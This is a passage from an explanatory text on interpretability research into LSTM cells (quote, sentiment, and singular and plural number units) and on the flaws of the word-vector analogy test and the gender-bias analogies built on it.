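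A cell can use this rule to record whether a quotation is open. At the opening mark, f = 0, i = 1 and g = 1, so the cell stores 1. At each character inside the quotation, f = 1 and i = 0, so the value stays at 1. At the closing mark, f = 0, i = 1 and g = −1, so the cell switches to −1. This works even if the same character opens and closes quotations, because g also depends on the previous outputs, which show whether a quotation is open.

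In practice, gates never quite reach 0 or 1, so stored values fade over long stretches of text. If the forget gate f is 0.99 at every character and nothing new enters, only 10% of the stored value remains after 230 characters. If f is 0.999, 79% remains. With a lower f, the cell works as a timer. At f = 0.97, a value of 1 falls to 0.54 after 20 characters and to 0.12 after 70.

Because the update adds the proposal to the old value, a cell can also count. With f = 1 and i = 1, it can add 1 for each opening bracket and subtract 1 for each closing one. In *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019) trained very small LSTMs on sequences of up to 50 correctly matched parentheses, then tested them on 5,000 sequences of 52 to 100. Networks with three hidden units made only one error across ten runs, and one hidden unit was practically enough.

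The networks failed when the sequences had two kinds of bracket that had to close in the right order, so that "([])" is allowed and "([)]" is not. The median LSTM got 31% of sequences right at the training lengths and 0.2% at longer lengths. Two counters cannot solve this task, because the network has to remember the order in which the brackets opened. A single cell is therefore better suited to tracking a flag, a timer or a tally than nested structure.

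### Quotation marks, line lengths and indentation

Karpathy and colleagues asked whether ordinary training on real text produces interpretable cells, such as one that tracks whether the text is inside quotation marks. Weights for such a cell are easy to write by hand, but training might never produce them. The team trained networks to predict the next character in either Tolstoy's *War and Peace* (3.3 million characters) or the Linux kernel source code (6.2 million), then examined the cells of the best LSTM for each text.

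One cell's value started high on each line and fell slowly with every character until the next line break. Other cells were active inside quotations, inside the parentheses after "if", or inside comments and strings in source code. Another became more active as the code was indented more deeply.

The quote cell held its value across a quotation of about 230 characters, although the training procedure traced each prediction error back through only the preceding 100 characters when adjusting the weights. An error at the end of a long quotation therefore could not reach the opening mark. Karpathy and colleagues suggested that the cells first develop on shorter quotations and then generalize. This is plausible because the network uses the same weights at every step, so a rule such as "keep the value until a quotation mark appears" works for 230 characters if it works for 50, provided the forget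 gate is close enough to 1.

Karpathy and colleagues showed only examples of interpretable cells. They did not explain how they picked these cells, ablate any of them, or report what share of all cells they could interpret. The examples prove that such cells exist, which was the stated aim, but the cells could be as rare as the best face detector in the network that produced the cat neuron.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the networks used this kind of information. Karpathy and colleagues compared the LSTMs with a model that predicts each character from only the previous 20. The LSTMs outperformed it most on characters that require a longer memory, such as brackets in the code and the line breaks in *War and Peace*, which come about every 70 characters. For the closing brace that ends a block of code, the LSTM was only slightly better when the opening brace was at most 20 characters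 back, within both models' range. Its advantage was much larger at distances of up to about 60 characters and then slowly shrank. So the network kept track of open braces, but less reliably than one might expect from the quote cell's long example.

The researchers also measured how often each gate was above 0.9 or below 0.1. Several cells had forget gates that were almost always above 0.9, so they kept their values for very long periods, and no cell consistently discarded its value at each step. Unlike the examples, these measurements cover all the cells, but they show only how long a cell keeps its value, not what the value represents.

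### The sentiment neuron

The best-known cell of the period came from OpenAI. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a single-layer LSTM variant with 4,096 units only to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews, about 38 billion characters. Training took a month on four graphics processors. They then ran labeled reviews through the trained network and used the final values of the 4,096 cells to predict whether each review was positive.

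The predictor was a logistic regression, which gives each unit one weight:

p(positive) = σ(b + Σ_k w_k x_k)

Here x_k is the final value of unit k after tanh, w_k is its weight, b is a constant, and σ converts the total to a probability. Fitting the classifier minimizes the prediction error plus an L1 penalty, λ Σ_k |w_k|, where λ sets the penalty's strength.

The more common penalty, on squared weights, favors dividing a job between units, as in Hinton's example of twin units. With absolute values, two weights of 0.5 incur the same penalty as one weight of 1, so dividing the job doesn't reduce the penalty. A unit also gets a weight of exactly zero if using it would reduce the error by less than it would add to the penalty. *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), OpenAI's announcement of the work, reports that the researchers noticed the classifier used surprisingly few units. They then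 found that one of these units was highly predictive.

Radford and colleagues tested the sentiment unit on full-length movie reviews from IMDB. Its values at the end of each review formed two clearly separated groups, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A single cutoff on this value classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. An established method that counts words and short phrases, trained on labeled reviews, reached 91.87%, and the best system at the time reached 94.09%. Radford and colleagues concluded that almost everything the network retained about sentiment was in this one unit.

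The unit's value also changes sensibly over the course of a text. OpenAI reports large shifts at words such as "best" and "horrendous", and at the ends of phrases and sentences. In a sentence about something that "got lost in the film", the value dropped after "lost" and again at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" expresses no opinion.

The researchers also used the network to write reviews with the unit fixed at 1 or −1 for every character. Reviews written with the unit at 1 praised a hammock and a pair of trousers, while those written with it at −1 complained about a blank package and earphones that didn't fit. Some of the negative reviews also contained praise, which Radford and colleagues thought might reflect the training data, where five-star reviews outnumbered one-star reviews by more than five to one. They printed ten random samples and did not report how often the control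 worked. But changing the unit did change the writing, which the correlation between the unit and labeled reviews could not show.

Radford and colleagues suggested that a network trained only to predict characters learns sentiment because it helps to predict what comes next in a review, since a customer who has complained for three sentences is unlikely to finish with "highly recommended". They also suggested that sentiment ends up in one unit because the LSTM's forget gate multiplies each cell's value separately. This distinguishes single cells from mixtures of cells, much as the ReLU does for the units of a classifier. A mixture of two cells with different forget gates would not keep its value in the same way as a single cell.

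The network's accuracy at classifying sentiment depended on the kind of text. On Yelp reviews of businesses, it reached 95.22% using all its units, slightly below the 95.64% of a simple classifier based on common word sequences. Adding ten thousand times as many labeled examples improved its accuracy by little more than one point. Radford and colleagues pointed out that Yelp reviews discuss hospitality and atmosphere, which product reviews rarely do. On a test of whether two captions describe similar things, the network was clearly worse than earlier systems.

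### What happens when the unit is deleted

Donnelly and Roegiest, in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, challenged the claim that one unit holds almost all the sentiment information. They trained a new network and found that it also had a strongly predictive unit, with the opposite sign, so the sentiment neuron in OpenAI's network was not an accident of one training run. Using the published weights of OpenAI's network, they then trained three classifiers on each of four collections of reviews, including SST and MR (short excerpts from movie reviews) and CR (short product reviews). One classifier used all the units, one used every unit except the sentiment neuron, and one used only the sentiment neuron.

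| Units available to the classifier | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| The sentiment neuron alone | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Deleting the unit never lowered accuracy by more than 0.7 points, and on SST it raised accuracy slightly. A classifier using only this unit came within a point of one using the full set of units on IMDB, as Radford and colleagues had found, but it was about three points less accurate on each of the short-review collections. On SST, it made 39% more errors than the classifier using the full set.

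Donnelly and Roegiest trained 1,000 classifiers, each on 100 randomly chosen units. Most of them beat the classifier that used only the sentiment neuron, whose score fell in the lower tail of the distribution. The sentiment neuron can't explain this, because a random set of 100 units has only a 2.4% chance of including it.

A hundred arbitrary units together can predict sentiment better than the best single unit. Suppose that each of 101 units indicates the correct sentiment only 60% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. A majority vote of the 101 is then correct about 98% of the time. The mistakes of real units overlap, so the gain is smaller, but units that are too unreliable individually to be called sentiment detectors can still contain plenty of information about sentiment together.

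The L1 penalty had hidden the information in the other units. When many units carry overlapping information, the penalty favors the best one and sets the others' weights to zero. A classifier that uses few units therefore does not show that the rest are uninformative.

Radford and colleagues had good evidence that the sentiment neuron was close to sufficient, at least on long reviews, because a classifier that has it needs little else. Donnelly and Roegiest showed that it is not necessary, because a classifier can do without it. The two results are compatible, but the claim that the information is in one unit and hardly anywhere else is wrong. The neuron's values still separate positive reviews from negative ones, and it matches the accuracy of roughly 100 other units.

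### What the deletion test leaves open

Donnelly and Roegiest did not change the language model in these experiments. They removed one number from the list the network produced after reading a review, then trained a new classifier on the rest. Their result shows where a classifier can find sentiment, but not whether the network uses the sentiment neuron to predict the next character.

At every step, each cell in an LSTM receives the outputs of all cells from the step before. If the sentiment neuron changes at the word "horrendous", other cells can pick up the change at the next character. Deleting the neuron's final value leaves that information in the other cells, so the test could not show whether sentiment was spread across the network from the start or the sentiment neuron supplied it to the others.

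Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, found that retraining the classifier also makes a large difference by itself. They trained a classifier to predict each English word's part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from the units of a translation network, ranked the units by their weights in the classifier, and kept only the top or bottom 10%. They then either set the other units to zero and left the classifier unchanged, or trained a new classifier on the units they kept.

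| Units kept | Same classifier, other units set to zero | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| Top 10% | 69.8% | 89.1% |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8% | 80.6% |

The same 10% of units can look nearly useless or fairly informative, depending on whether the classifier is allowed to adapt. Even high scores need a baseline, because giving each word its most common part of speech, without any network, scores 91.6%.

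To test whether OpenAI's network needs its sentiment neuron, a researcher would have to hold the neuron at its average value while the network processes an opinionated review, so that the change reaches the other cells, and measure how much worse the network predicts the rest of the review. This would not involve any retraining. Fixing the neuron at 1 or −1 is an intervention of this kind, but it shows only that the neuron can steer the text the network generates. The network might generate much the same reviews with the neuron held at its average.

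When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every SST test sentence, the classifier that used all the units fell from 91.76% to 52.17% accuracy. One extra word hardly affected the much longer IMDB reviews, but ten copies lowered accuracy to 50.30%. A classifier that used each unit's average over the whole text, instead of its final value, still scored 89% on SST with the extra word. The test did not isolate the sentiment neuron, but the results fit Radford and colleagues' description of it as a running estimate of local sentiment. A final value depends heavily on the latest words, so "sentiment of the review" would be too strong a label for it.

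### Two cells for singular and plural

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) ablated units in an existing language model, without retraining it, and measured the model's own predictions. The model was an LSTM with two layers of 650 units, trained on Wikipedia. The sentiment neuron had not been tested this way.

The task was agreement between subject and verb. After "The boy near the cars", the verb should be "greets", even though the nearest noun, "cars", is plural. Lakretz and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the model gave the right form of the verb a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. They wrote templates for several sentence structures and generated 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns. Then they set the model's 1,300 units to zero, one at a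 time.

Two units stood out. The table shows some of their results. A dash means that accuracy fell by less than 10 points.

| Sentence up to the verb | Intact model | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy near the cars | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| The boys near the car | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| The boy near the cars kindly | 91.2% | – | 54.0% |
| The boys near the car kindly | 99.2% | 63.7% | – |
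| The boy openly and deliberately | 98.7% | – | 82.0% |
| The boys openly and deliberately | 99.3% | 79.2% | – |

Removing unit 988 reduced accuracy only when the subject was singular, and removing unit 776 reduced it only when the subject was plural. No other single removal consistently reduced accuracy to around chance on the hard sentences, where the two nouns differ in number.

On a standard collection of sentences from real text, removing the plural unit lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing the singular unit had no comparable effect. A researcher who used only that collection would have missed the singular unit. Similarly, overall accuracy in image classifiers did not reflect the importance of the waterfall unit.

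For short sentences such as "the boy greets", removing any single unit made almost no difference, so the model must also have stored number outside the two long-range units. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier to read the subject's number from all the other units when the subject appeared, then applied it to later words. It worked for a few words but gave reversed answers at the second noun, because these units had switched to the number of the latest noun. Removing the ten short-range units they identified in the second layer hurt performance on the easy sentences significantly more than removing random sets of ten. The two long-range units are therefore necessary for only some sentences, and a test on easy sentences alone would have made them look redundant.

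The gates let the two units keep the subject's number until the verb. In unit 988, the input gate opens at a singular subject and the forget gate drops, which clears the old value and stores the new one. Through "near the cars", the forget gate stays near 1 and the input gate near 0, so the plural noun barely changes the cell. The output gate opens just before the verb. Unit 776 does the same for plural subjects. The weights from each unit to the verbs have opposite signs for singular and plural forms, as expected if the units determine which form the network predicts.

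The gates of the number units need a signal that a subject's verb has not yet appeared. Lakretz and colleagues looked for units that track sentence structure by using all the units to predict how many grammatical phrases are open at each word. Unit 1150, one of those that contributed most to the prediction, rose at the subject, stayed high until the verb and then dropped abruptly, even when another clause with its own verb came in between. Its connections to the forget gates of the two number units were 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average incoming weight, and those to their input gates were 16.2 and 7.2 below it.

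A simplified version with invented weights shows why those signs work. Let s be the syntax unit's output, 1 while a subject awaits its verb and −1 otherwise. Let the number cell store −1 for singular and 1 for plural, and let its gates depend only on s:

f = σ(4s)

i = σ(−4s)

While s = 1, the forget gate f is 0.982 and the input gate i is 0.018. If the cell holds −1 for "boy" and the candidate value from "cars" is 1, the new value is 0.982 × (−1) + 0.018 × 1 = −0.964, so the cell still stores singular. After the verb, s = −1 and the gates swap values, so the next plural noun changes the cell to about 0.965.

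The number and syntax units that Lakretz and colleagues found form a circuit in the sense of the Circuits project, whose first essay appeared a year later. Ablation shows that the model depends on the two number units, and ablating the syntax units as a group impaired performance on most of the hard sentences. The evidence linking syntax unit 1150 to the number units is weaker. It rests on the unit's activity and weights, and the researchers did not report removing unit 1150 alone or cutting its connections to the number units. They repeated the key findings in models with other random starting weights and settings.

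### Finding cells without choosing them by hand

Lakretz and colleagues tested every unit, but for one property they had picked in advance. Two related groups tried to let the network indicate which units matter, mainly in translation systems. Anthony Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, reasoned that if networks trained separately all develop a unit with much the same behavior, that unit is probably important. (This Bau is not the David Bau of *Network Dissection*.) They trained 18 LSTM networks with 500 units in the layer they studied, three for each of six tasks. Five of the tasks were translation from English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, and the sixth was copying English. Their simplest score for a unit i in network m was

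MaxCorr(i, m) = max over j and m′ ≠ m of |ρ(x_i, x_j)|

where ρ is the correlation between the activations of unit i and those of unit j in another network m′, over the same words. No human labels are involved.

To check the ranking, they set units to zero while an English-Spanish network was translating. Erasing the top 50 units lowered BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for similarity to human translations, by 15 to 20 points, while erasing the bottom 50 lowered it by 2 or 3. When they used a method that ranks directions instead of units, erasing only five directions lowered BLEU by 15 points. The most important information was therefore more concentrated in certain mixtures of units than in single units, as Fong and Vedaldi found for images.

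Many of the top units tracked simple things. In one English-Spanish network, the word's position in the sentence accounted for 92% of the variation in unit 464, and the identity of the current word accounted for 94% of the variation in unit 260. The researchers also found cells that resemble Karpathy's. In each of the 15 translation networks, they looked for the unit that best detected words inside parentheses, quotation marks or brackets. They scored the units by F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector. The best units scored between 0.37 and 0.76, and in 13 of the 15 networks the best unit scored well above the second best. Although several of the detectors were mediocre, finding them across networks is better evidence that training tends to produce such cells than a few examples from one network.

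One unit in an English-Arabic network was positive for present-tense verbs and negative for past-tense ones, including irregular verbs such as "held". It also responded weakly to some nouns ending in "s", apparently because they resemble verbs. Units in the other translation networks correlated with it, with absolute values up to 0.69 for French and 0.51 for Chinese, which does not usually mark tense. The networks that only copied English had the weakest matches, with correlations of at most 0.33. The task influenced which concepts got their own units, as it did in the scene classifiers that developed lamp detectors.

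Some units tracked features that researchers would probably not have thought to label. One responded to numbers at the start of a sentence but not elsewhere, apparently because such numbers introduce items in a list. The main argument for ranking units without labels is that it can find units like these.

Bau and colleagues then tried to control translations. To change a word from past to present, they replaced the unit's activation on that word with

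α = μ₁ + β(μ₁ − μ₂)

Here μ₁ is the unit's average for the present tense, μ₂ is its average for the past, and β sets how far to overshoot. If μ₁ were 0.3 and μ₂ were −0.2, β = 1 would give 0.8. Changing one unit in the English-Spanish network turned past into present in 67% of cases and present into past in 49%. In most of the remaining cases, the translated word had no tense at all. At the best setting, BLEU fell by about two points. Grammatical number and gender were harder to control, with success rates of 37% and 21% even when the researchers changed five units at once. They suspected that these properties are spread over more units.

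The success rates are firmer evidence than the ten generated reviews for the sentiment neuron. Still, some of the example translations required extreme values, such as −20 for French and −50 for Chinese, while an LSTM's outputs normally lie between −1 and 1. Results at such values show that the unit can push the translation toward a tense, but they are weaker evidence of how much it contributes in ordinary use.

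Dalvi and colleagues, a group with many of the same members, added a ranking that does use labels. They trained a classifier to predict a property of each word from all the units, with both an L1 penalty and a squared penalty on its weights:

loss = −Σ_i log p(l_i | x_i) + λ₁ Σ|θ| + λ₂ Σθ²

Here l_i is the correct label for word i, p is the probability that the classifier gives it, and θ is the weights. The first penalty favors a few strong units, as in OpenAI's classifier. The second helps the classifier keep whole groups of units that behave alike, instead of discarding all but one unit in each group. For each label, the researchers sorted the units by the size of their weights and counted how many it took to reach 25% of the total.

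Small, fixed classes of words were easier to localize than large, open ones. A couple of units were enough for the names of months, and fewer than ten for the end of a sentence, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took several dozen. The exact counts depend on the 25% cutoff and the strength of the penalties, so the comparison between categories is more informative than any single number. Dalvi and colleagues also listed the ten words that most activated some of the units. For one unit, nine of the ten were months and the tenth was "presidential". The list for a negation unit included "no", "not" and "neither", along with "appeal".

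Erasing the translation network's units that best predicted parts of speech lowered translation quality less than erasing the units that recurred most across networks, but more than erasing the units that recurred least. The rankings by part-of-speech prediction and by recurrence overlapped, and both included units for word position.

Neither group reported what share of all units matched something nameable, though *Network Dissection* had done so for image classifiers. Both groups chose candidate units by ranking them instead of picking them by hand, but people still named many of the units by looking at colored text or lists of words. Both left the transformer, which soon replaced the LSTM in translation and language modeling, to future work.

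## What does arithmetic on word vectors show?

In the 2010s, the best-known evidence for meaningful directions came from word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" supposedly gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen". The example became a standard illustration of what networks learn from text, and later of the prejudices they pick up. However, it depends on a rule that excludes the three input words as answers. Without that rule, the nearest word is usually one of them, in this case "king".

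### Learning a word from its neighbors

*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) described the two methods now known as word2vec. One predicts a missing word from the average of the vectors of the four words before it and the four words after it. The other, skip-gram, uses a single word to predict its neighbors up to ten positions away, with less weight on the distant ones. Earlier neural language models passed the vectors through a layer of nonlinear units. Removing that layer made it possible to learn good vectors from 1.6 billion words in less than a day.

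In the most common version of skip-gram, word i has a vector w_i for when it is the starting word, and word j has a separate vector c_j for when it is the neighbor. The model's estimate that the two really occur together is

p(i, j are neighbors) = σ(w_i · c_j)

The dot product w_i · c_j is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. Training raises this product for pairs that occur together in the text and lowers it for pairs drawn at random. Words with the same neighbors, such as "Tuesday" and "Thursday", therefore end up with similar vectors.

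Each entry of a word vector is a unit, but this procedure has no step that acts on each entry separately, as a ReLU or a forget gate does. If Q is a rotation matrix, then (Qw_i) · (Qc_j) = w_i · c_j, so rotating all the vectors together leaves every prediction unchanged. The training objective therefore doesn't favor giving gender or tense its own entry, and arithmetic on word vectors is evidence about directions rather than units.

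### The analogy test

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, proposed that a relation between words, such as singular and plural, corresponds to a constant difference between their vectors. To answer the question "a is to a* as b is to what?", they added the difference between the first two words to the third and took the nearest word:

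y = b + (a* − a)

answer = arg max_w cos(w, y), where cos(w, y) = (w · y) / (‖w‖ ‖y‖)

Each letter stands for a word's vector, scaled to length 1. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

The word vectors came from a recurrent network trained on 320 million words of broadcast news. On 8,000 grammar questions, such as "good is to better as rough is to what?", the best vectors gave the right answer 39.6% of the time. Vectors from latent semantic analysis, an older technique, were right at most 16.5% of the time. Guessing would almost never succeed.

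The word2vec paper introduced a larger test with 8,869 questions about meaning (capitals, currencies, family members) and 10,675 about grammar. Only the exact word counted, so synonyms were marked wrong. Skip-gram vectors with 1,000 dimensions, trained on six billion words of Google News, answered 65.6% of the questions correctly, with nearly equal scores on meaning and grammar. Averaging the difference over ten example pairs instead of using one raised the accuracy of the best vectors by about 10 percentage points. Some errors are understandable. Given "Japan is to sushi", the method matched Germany with bratwurst but France with tapas, and given "copper is to Cu", it matched uranium with plutonium.

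The same paper mentions, in parentheses, that "we discard the input question words during this search." An invented example with two-number vectors and a five-word vocabulary shows why this matters. The question is "man is to woman as king is to what?"

| Word | Vector | Cosine with king + (woman − man) | Cosine with king − (woman − man) |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | (1, 0) | 0.460 | 0.776 |
| woman | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.690 | 0.922 |
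| king | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.986 | 0.970 |
| queen | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.981 | 0.823 |
| apple | (0.8, −0.6) | −0.164 | 0.243 |

The difference woman − man is (−0.04, 0.28), and adding it to "king" gives (0.56, 1.08). The nearest word to that point is "king", but once the rule excludes "man", "woman" and "king", the nearest is "queen". The last column shows the result of subtracting the difference instead. This moves the point in the wrong direction, but "queen" is still the nearest remaining word because it was already close to "king". A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the difference was the right one.

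### What earned the correct answers

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, found that real vectors behave like the example. He ran the word2vec test on skip-gram vectors trained on web text and Wikipedia. When he allowed the input words as answers, the nearest word was the starting word b in 93% of cases and a* in another 5%.

Linzen then tested methods that use less information, with the input words excluded as answers. The standard method scored 60% overall. Ignoring the first pair and returning the nearest neighbor of b scored 24%, and searching near a* and b while ignoring a scored 31%. For plurals, the nearest neighbor of b was right 70% of the time, and even subtracting the difference instead of adding it was right 45% of the time, because a word like "bananas" is already close to "banana". The standard method still beat these baselines in every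 category, so the difference between the first two words does contribute something.

He also reversed the questions, so that "Chicago is to Illinois as Sacramento is to what?" became "Illinois is to Chicago as California is to what?" Reversing a question only flips the sign of the difference, so if the test measured nothing but consistent differences, accuracy would stay the same. It fell by 11 points on average, and by much more in some categories, from 69% to 17% for cities and states and from 90% to 53% for well-known capitals. A state has many cities, so no single difference can lead back to the right one, but this doesn't explain the drop for capitals. The categories where accuracy fell most also tended to be those where the nearest-neighbor baseline fell (correlation 0.72), which suggests that crowding around the starting word, not the difference, explains much of the change.

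Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, made the problem explicit by splitting the score of the correct answer b* into three parts. Writing o_a for a* − a and o_b for b* − b, and leaving out the division by length,

(b + o_a) · b* = b · b* + o_a · o_b + o_a · b

The first part measures how similar the starting word and the answer are. The second measures whether the two differences agree, which is what the test was meant to detect. The third does not involve the answer at all. In the example above, the three parts are 0.936, 0.058 and 0.200. With input words allowed and all word vectors scaled to length 1, b* beats b only if

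o_a · o_b > 1 − b · b*

Here the left side is 0.058 and the right side is 0.064, so the answer is "king" by a narrow margin. In the Google News vectors, Fournier and colleagues found that the first part was the largest, while the second was positive for every relation but almost always smaller. The differences in this example are short, whereas real ones are about as long as the word vectors. With real vectors, the arithmetic usually stays near b because the differences point in such varied directions.

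Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, rejected constant differences both as a model of how word vectors represent relations and as a benchmark, because the method, like two others that score higher, depends on how similar the words already are. According to Fournier and colleagues, the 2017 study found that accuracy on a relation correlates with the similarity of the words within its pairs.

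Which relations work also depends on the test set. The Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), from 2016, has forty relations with fifty word pairs each, in four broad types. Fournier and colleagues report these accuracies for the Google News vectors:

| Type of relation | Example | Input words excluded | Input words allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | noun and plural | 68.6% | 9.9% |
| Word formation | acquired, reacquired | 15.8% | 0.5% |
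| Facts about the world | France, Paris | 19.8% | 20.3% |
| Relations between meanings | afraid, terrified | 6.3% | 0.6% |

Arithmetic on word vectors succeeds mostly on inflection. The 2013 questions about meaning relied heavily on capitals and cities, so their 66% score is weak evidence about meaning in general. Oddly, allowing input words as answers does not lower the score for questions on facts about the world, probably because an input word is the right answer to some of them, for instance when two things share a color.

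### Doctors, nurses and programmers

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) took the title of *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* from an analogy produced by the Google News word vectors. They reported that the same vectors match "father is to doctor" with "mother is to nurse", and argued that software built on such vectors could amplify sexism, for example by ranking a male computer scientist's web page above a page identical except for a woman's name.

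Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019, *Fair is Better than Sensational*) repeated the best-known queries with and without the rule that excludes the input words as answers. With the rule, "man is to computer programmer as woman is to what?" gave "homemaker", and the doctor question gave "gynecologist", or "nurse" when they used "he" and "she". Without it, the answers were "computer programmer" and "doctor", and accuracy on the whole word2vec test fell from 74% to 21%. The rule makes sense when the four words must differ, as with capitals. For the doctor question, it rules out "doctor", the one answer that would show no bias, so "nurse" can't count as a failure to answer "doctor".

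People also choose which questions to ask and which answers to print. Nissim and colleagues examined a 2019 paper in which Manzini and colleagues looked for racial and religious bias. The first version printed an analogy linking Black people with criminals and white people with police, but Manzini and colleagues had accidentally entered the words in the wrong order, and the query had produced the reverse pairing. In a later version, one of the printed answers ranked 7,172nd on average when Nissim and colleagues repeated the search, so far down the list that someone could find support there for almost any claim.

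Bolukbasi and colleagues had partly anticipated this problem. For their main analysis they did not pick the questions by hand. They scored every pair of words x and y by how well its difference lines up with the difference between "she" and "he":

S(x, y) = cos(she − he, x − y) if ‖x − y‖ ≤ δ, and 0 otherwise

The threshold δ, set at 1, excludes pairs of unrelated words. Ten crowd workers judged each of the 150 best pairs. At least five workers rated 72 of the pairs as appropriate for the two genders, such as "queen" and "king", and at least five rated 29 as stereotyped, such as "sewing" and "carpentry". Letting the program choose the pairs removes much of the experimenter's influence, and the count of 29 in 150 is more informative than one striking example.

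But the formula cannot pair a word with itself, since x − x has no direction. When Nissim and colleagues adapted it to the doctor question, the answer was "doctors", "nurse", "midwife", "gynecologist", "nurse midwife" or "woman", depending on δ and on how many of the most frequent words they searched. The original cutoff of 50,000 words excluded "gynecologist", which ranks 51,839th.

The vectors may still be biased, and Nissim and colleagues insist that they are. The Bolukbasi paper has better evidence of bias that doesn't use analogies. Bolukbasi and colleagues took the dot product of each occupation's vector with the difference between "she" and "he", and compared the results with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation is. The rank correlation was 0.51. They then computed the same numbers from GloVe vectors, which were trained with a different algorithm on different text,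 and the two sets had a rank correlation of 0.81. This procedure doesn't search for the nearest word or exclude any words. It compares a direction with human judgments, much as Network Dissection compares a unit with human labels.

### The regularity that remains

The critics had shown that the test is a poor measure, but had not shown that word vectors lack consistent differences. Fournier and colleagues separated the two questions by comparing correct word pairs with shuffled ones, such as France with Ottawa and China with Paris.

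Differences between word vectors can line up even when the vectors don't represent the relation between the words. If country names lie in one region and capitals in another, every difference from a country to a capital points in roughly the same direction, including the one from France to Ottawa. The vectors represent the relation "capital of" only if the correct pairs line up better than shuffled ones. Fournier and colleagues measured this with a pairing consistency score, which is the chance that the cosine between two correct differences is larger than the cosine between two shuffled ones. A score of 0.5 means no regularity, and 1 means perfect separation.

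| Type of relation | Average cosine, correct pairs | Average cosine, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Word formation | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Facts about the world | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Relations between meanings | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

All four scores are above chance, but only inflection comes anywhere near a constant difference, and even there the average cosine is 0.295, an angle of about 73 degrees. For facts such as capitals, most of the alignment remains when the pairs are shuffled, so it reflects where the two groups of words lie and not which capital belongs to which country. The strongest evidence therefore comes from verb endings, and the famous examples with Paris and Tokyo are among the weaker. Fournier and colleagues also scored the input word vectors of two transformers, BERT and GPT-2, and found a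 broadly similar pattern. Whether such arithmetic works deeper inside a transformer is a separate question.

Combining several gendered word pairs gives a better gender direction than any one pair, even when the individual differences barely agree. Bolukbasi and colleagues noted that the differences between the word vectors in each pair are "not parallel in practice", partly because "man" has other uses, as in "oh man!" They took the differences for ten pairs, including "she" and "he" and "daughter" and "son", and found that one direction accounted for most of the variation among them, far more than for ten random vectors.

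Kennedy, Schofield and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering linguistic (ir)regularities in word embeddings through max-margin separating hyperplanes*, studied 19 published sets of word vectors. Differences for the same relation were nearly perpendicular to each other on average, with a mean cosine between 0.05 and 0.11. They fitted a flat boundary that separates the starting words of a relation (countries) from the answers (capitals), and used the direction perpendicular to it instead of the average difference. They fitted the boundary on 49 pairs, tested it on the fiftieth, and allowed the input words as answers. Their method, which also favors candidates that resemble the known answers, did best on all 19 sets. On the Google News vectors, it scored 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.35 for adding the average difference.

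A method that ignores differences between vectors, and looks for a word close to the starting word that belongs to the same class as the other answers, scored 0.54, so the fitted direction helps, but modestly. A boundary between countries and capitals also doesn't determine which capital goes with which country. That part of the answer comes from the closeness of "Paris" to "France", as in Linzen's baseline. As Fong and Vedaldi found for image classifiers, a direction fitted to many labeled examples captures a concept better than a direction taken from one or two. The 2013 claim was partly right. Word vectors contain directions for grammatical and some other distinctions, such as gender, but one difference does not carry over intact from pair to pair.

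### Why neighbors could produce directions

Nobody trained word2vec to solve analogies, so any regularity must come from the pattern of which words appear near which. Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 what skip-gram computes. As Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, state the result, training has reached its optimum when

w_i · c_j = log [ p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j)) ] − log k

Here p(i, j) is the probability that i and j occur together, p(i) and p(j) are the probabilities of each word occurring, and k is the number of random pairs drawn for each real one. The first logarithm is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words. If "king" and "crown" occur together 20 times as often as they would by chance, their PMI is log 20, or about 3.0. Word vectors have far fewer entries than the vocabulary has words, so they can satisfy the equation only approximately.

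Subtracting the equation for "man" from the one for "king" cancels k and the overall frequency of the neighbor:

(w_king − w_man) · c_j = log [ p(j | king) / p(j | man) ]

The difference between the two vectors thus records, for each possible neighbor j, how many times more often j appears near "king" than near "man". The analogy holds if the ratios for "queen" and "woman" are the same. If "crown" is 20 times as common near "king" as near "man", it should also be 20 times as common near "queen" as near "woman", and likewise for every other neighbor. This explains how a difference between vectors can carry meaning, but not why the ratios should match.

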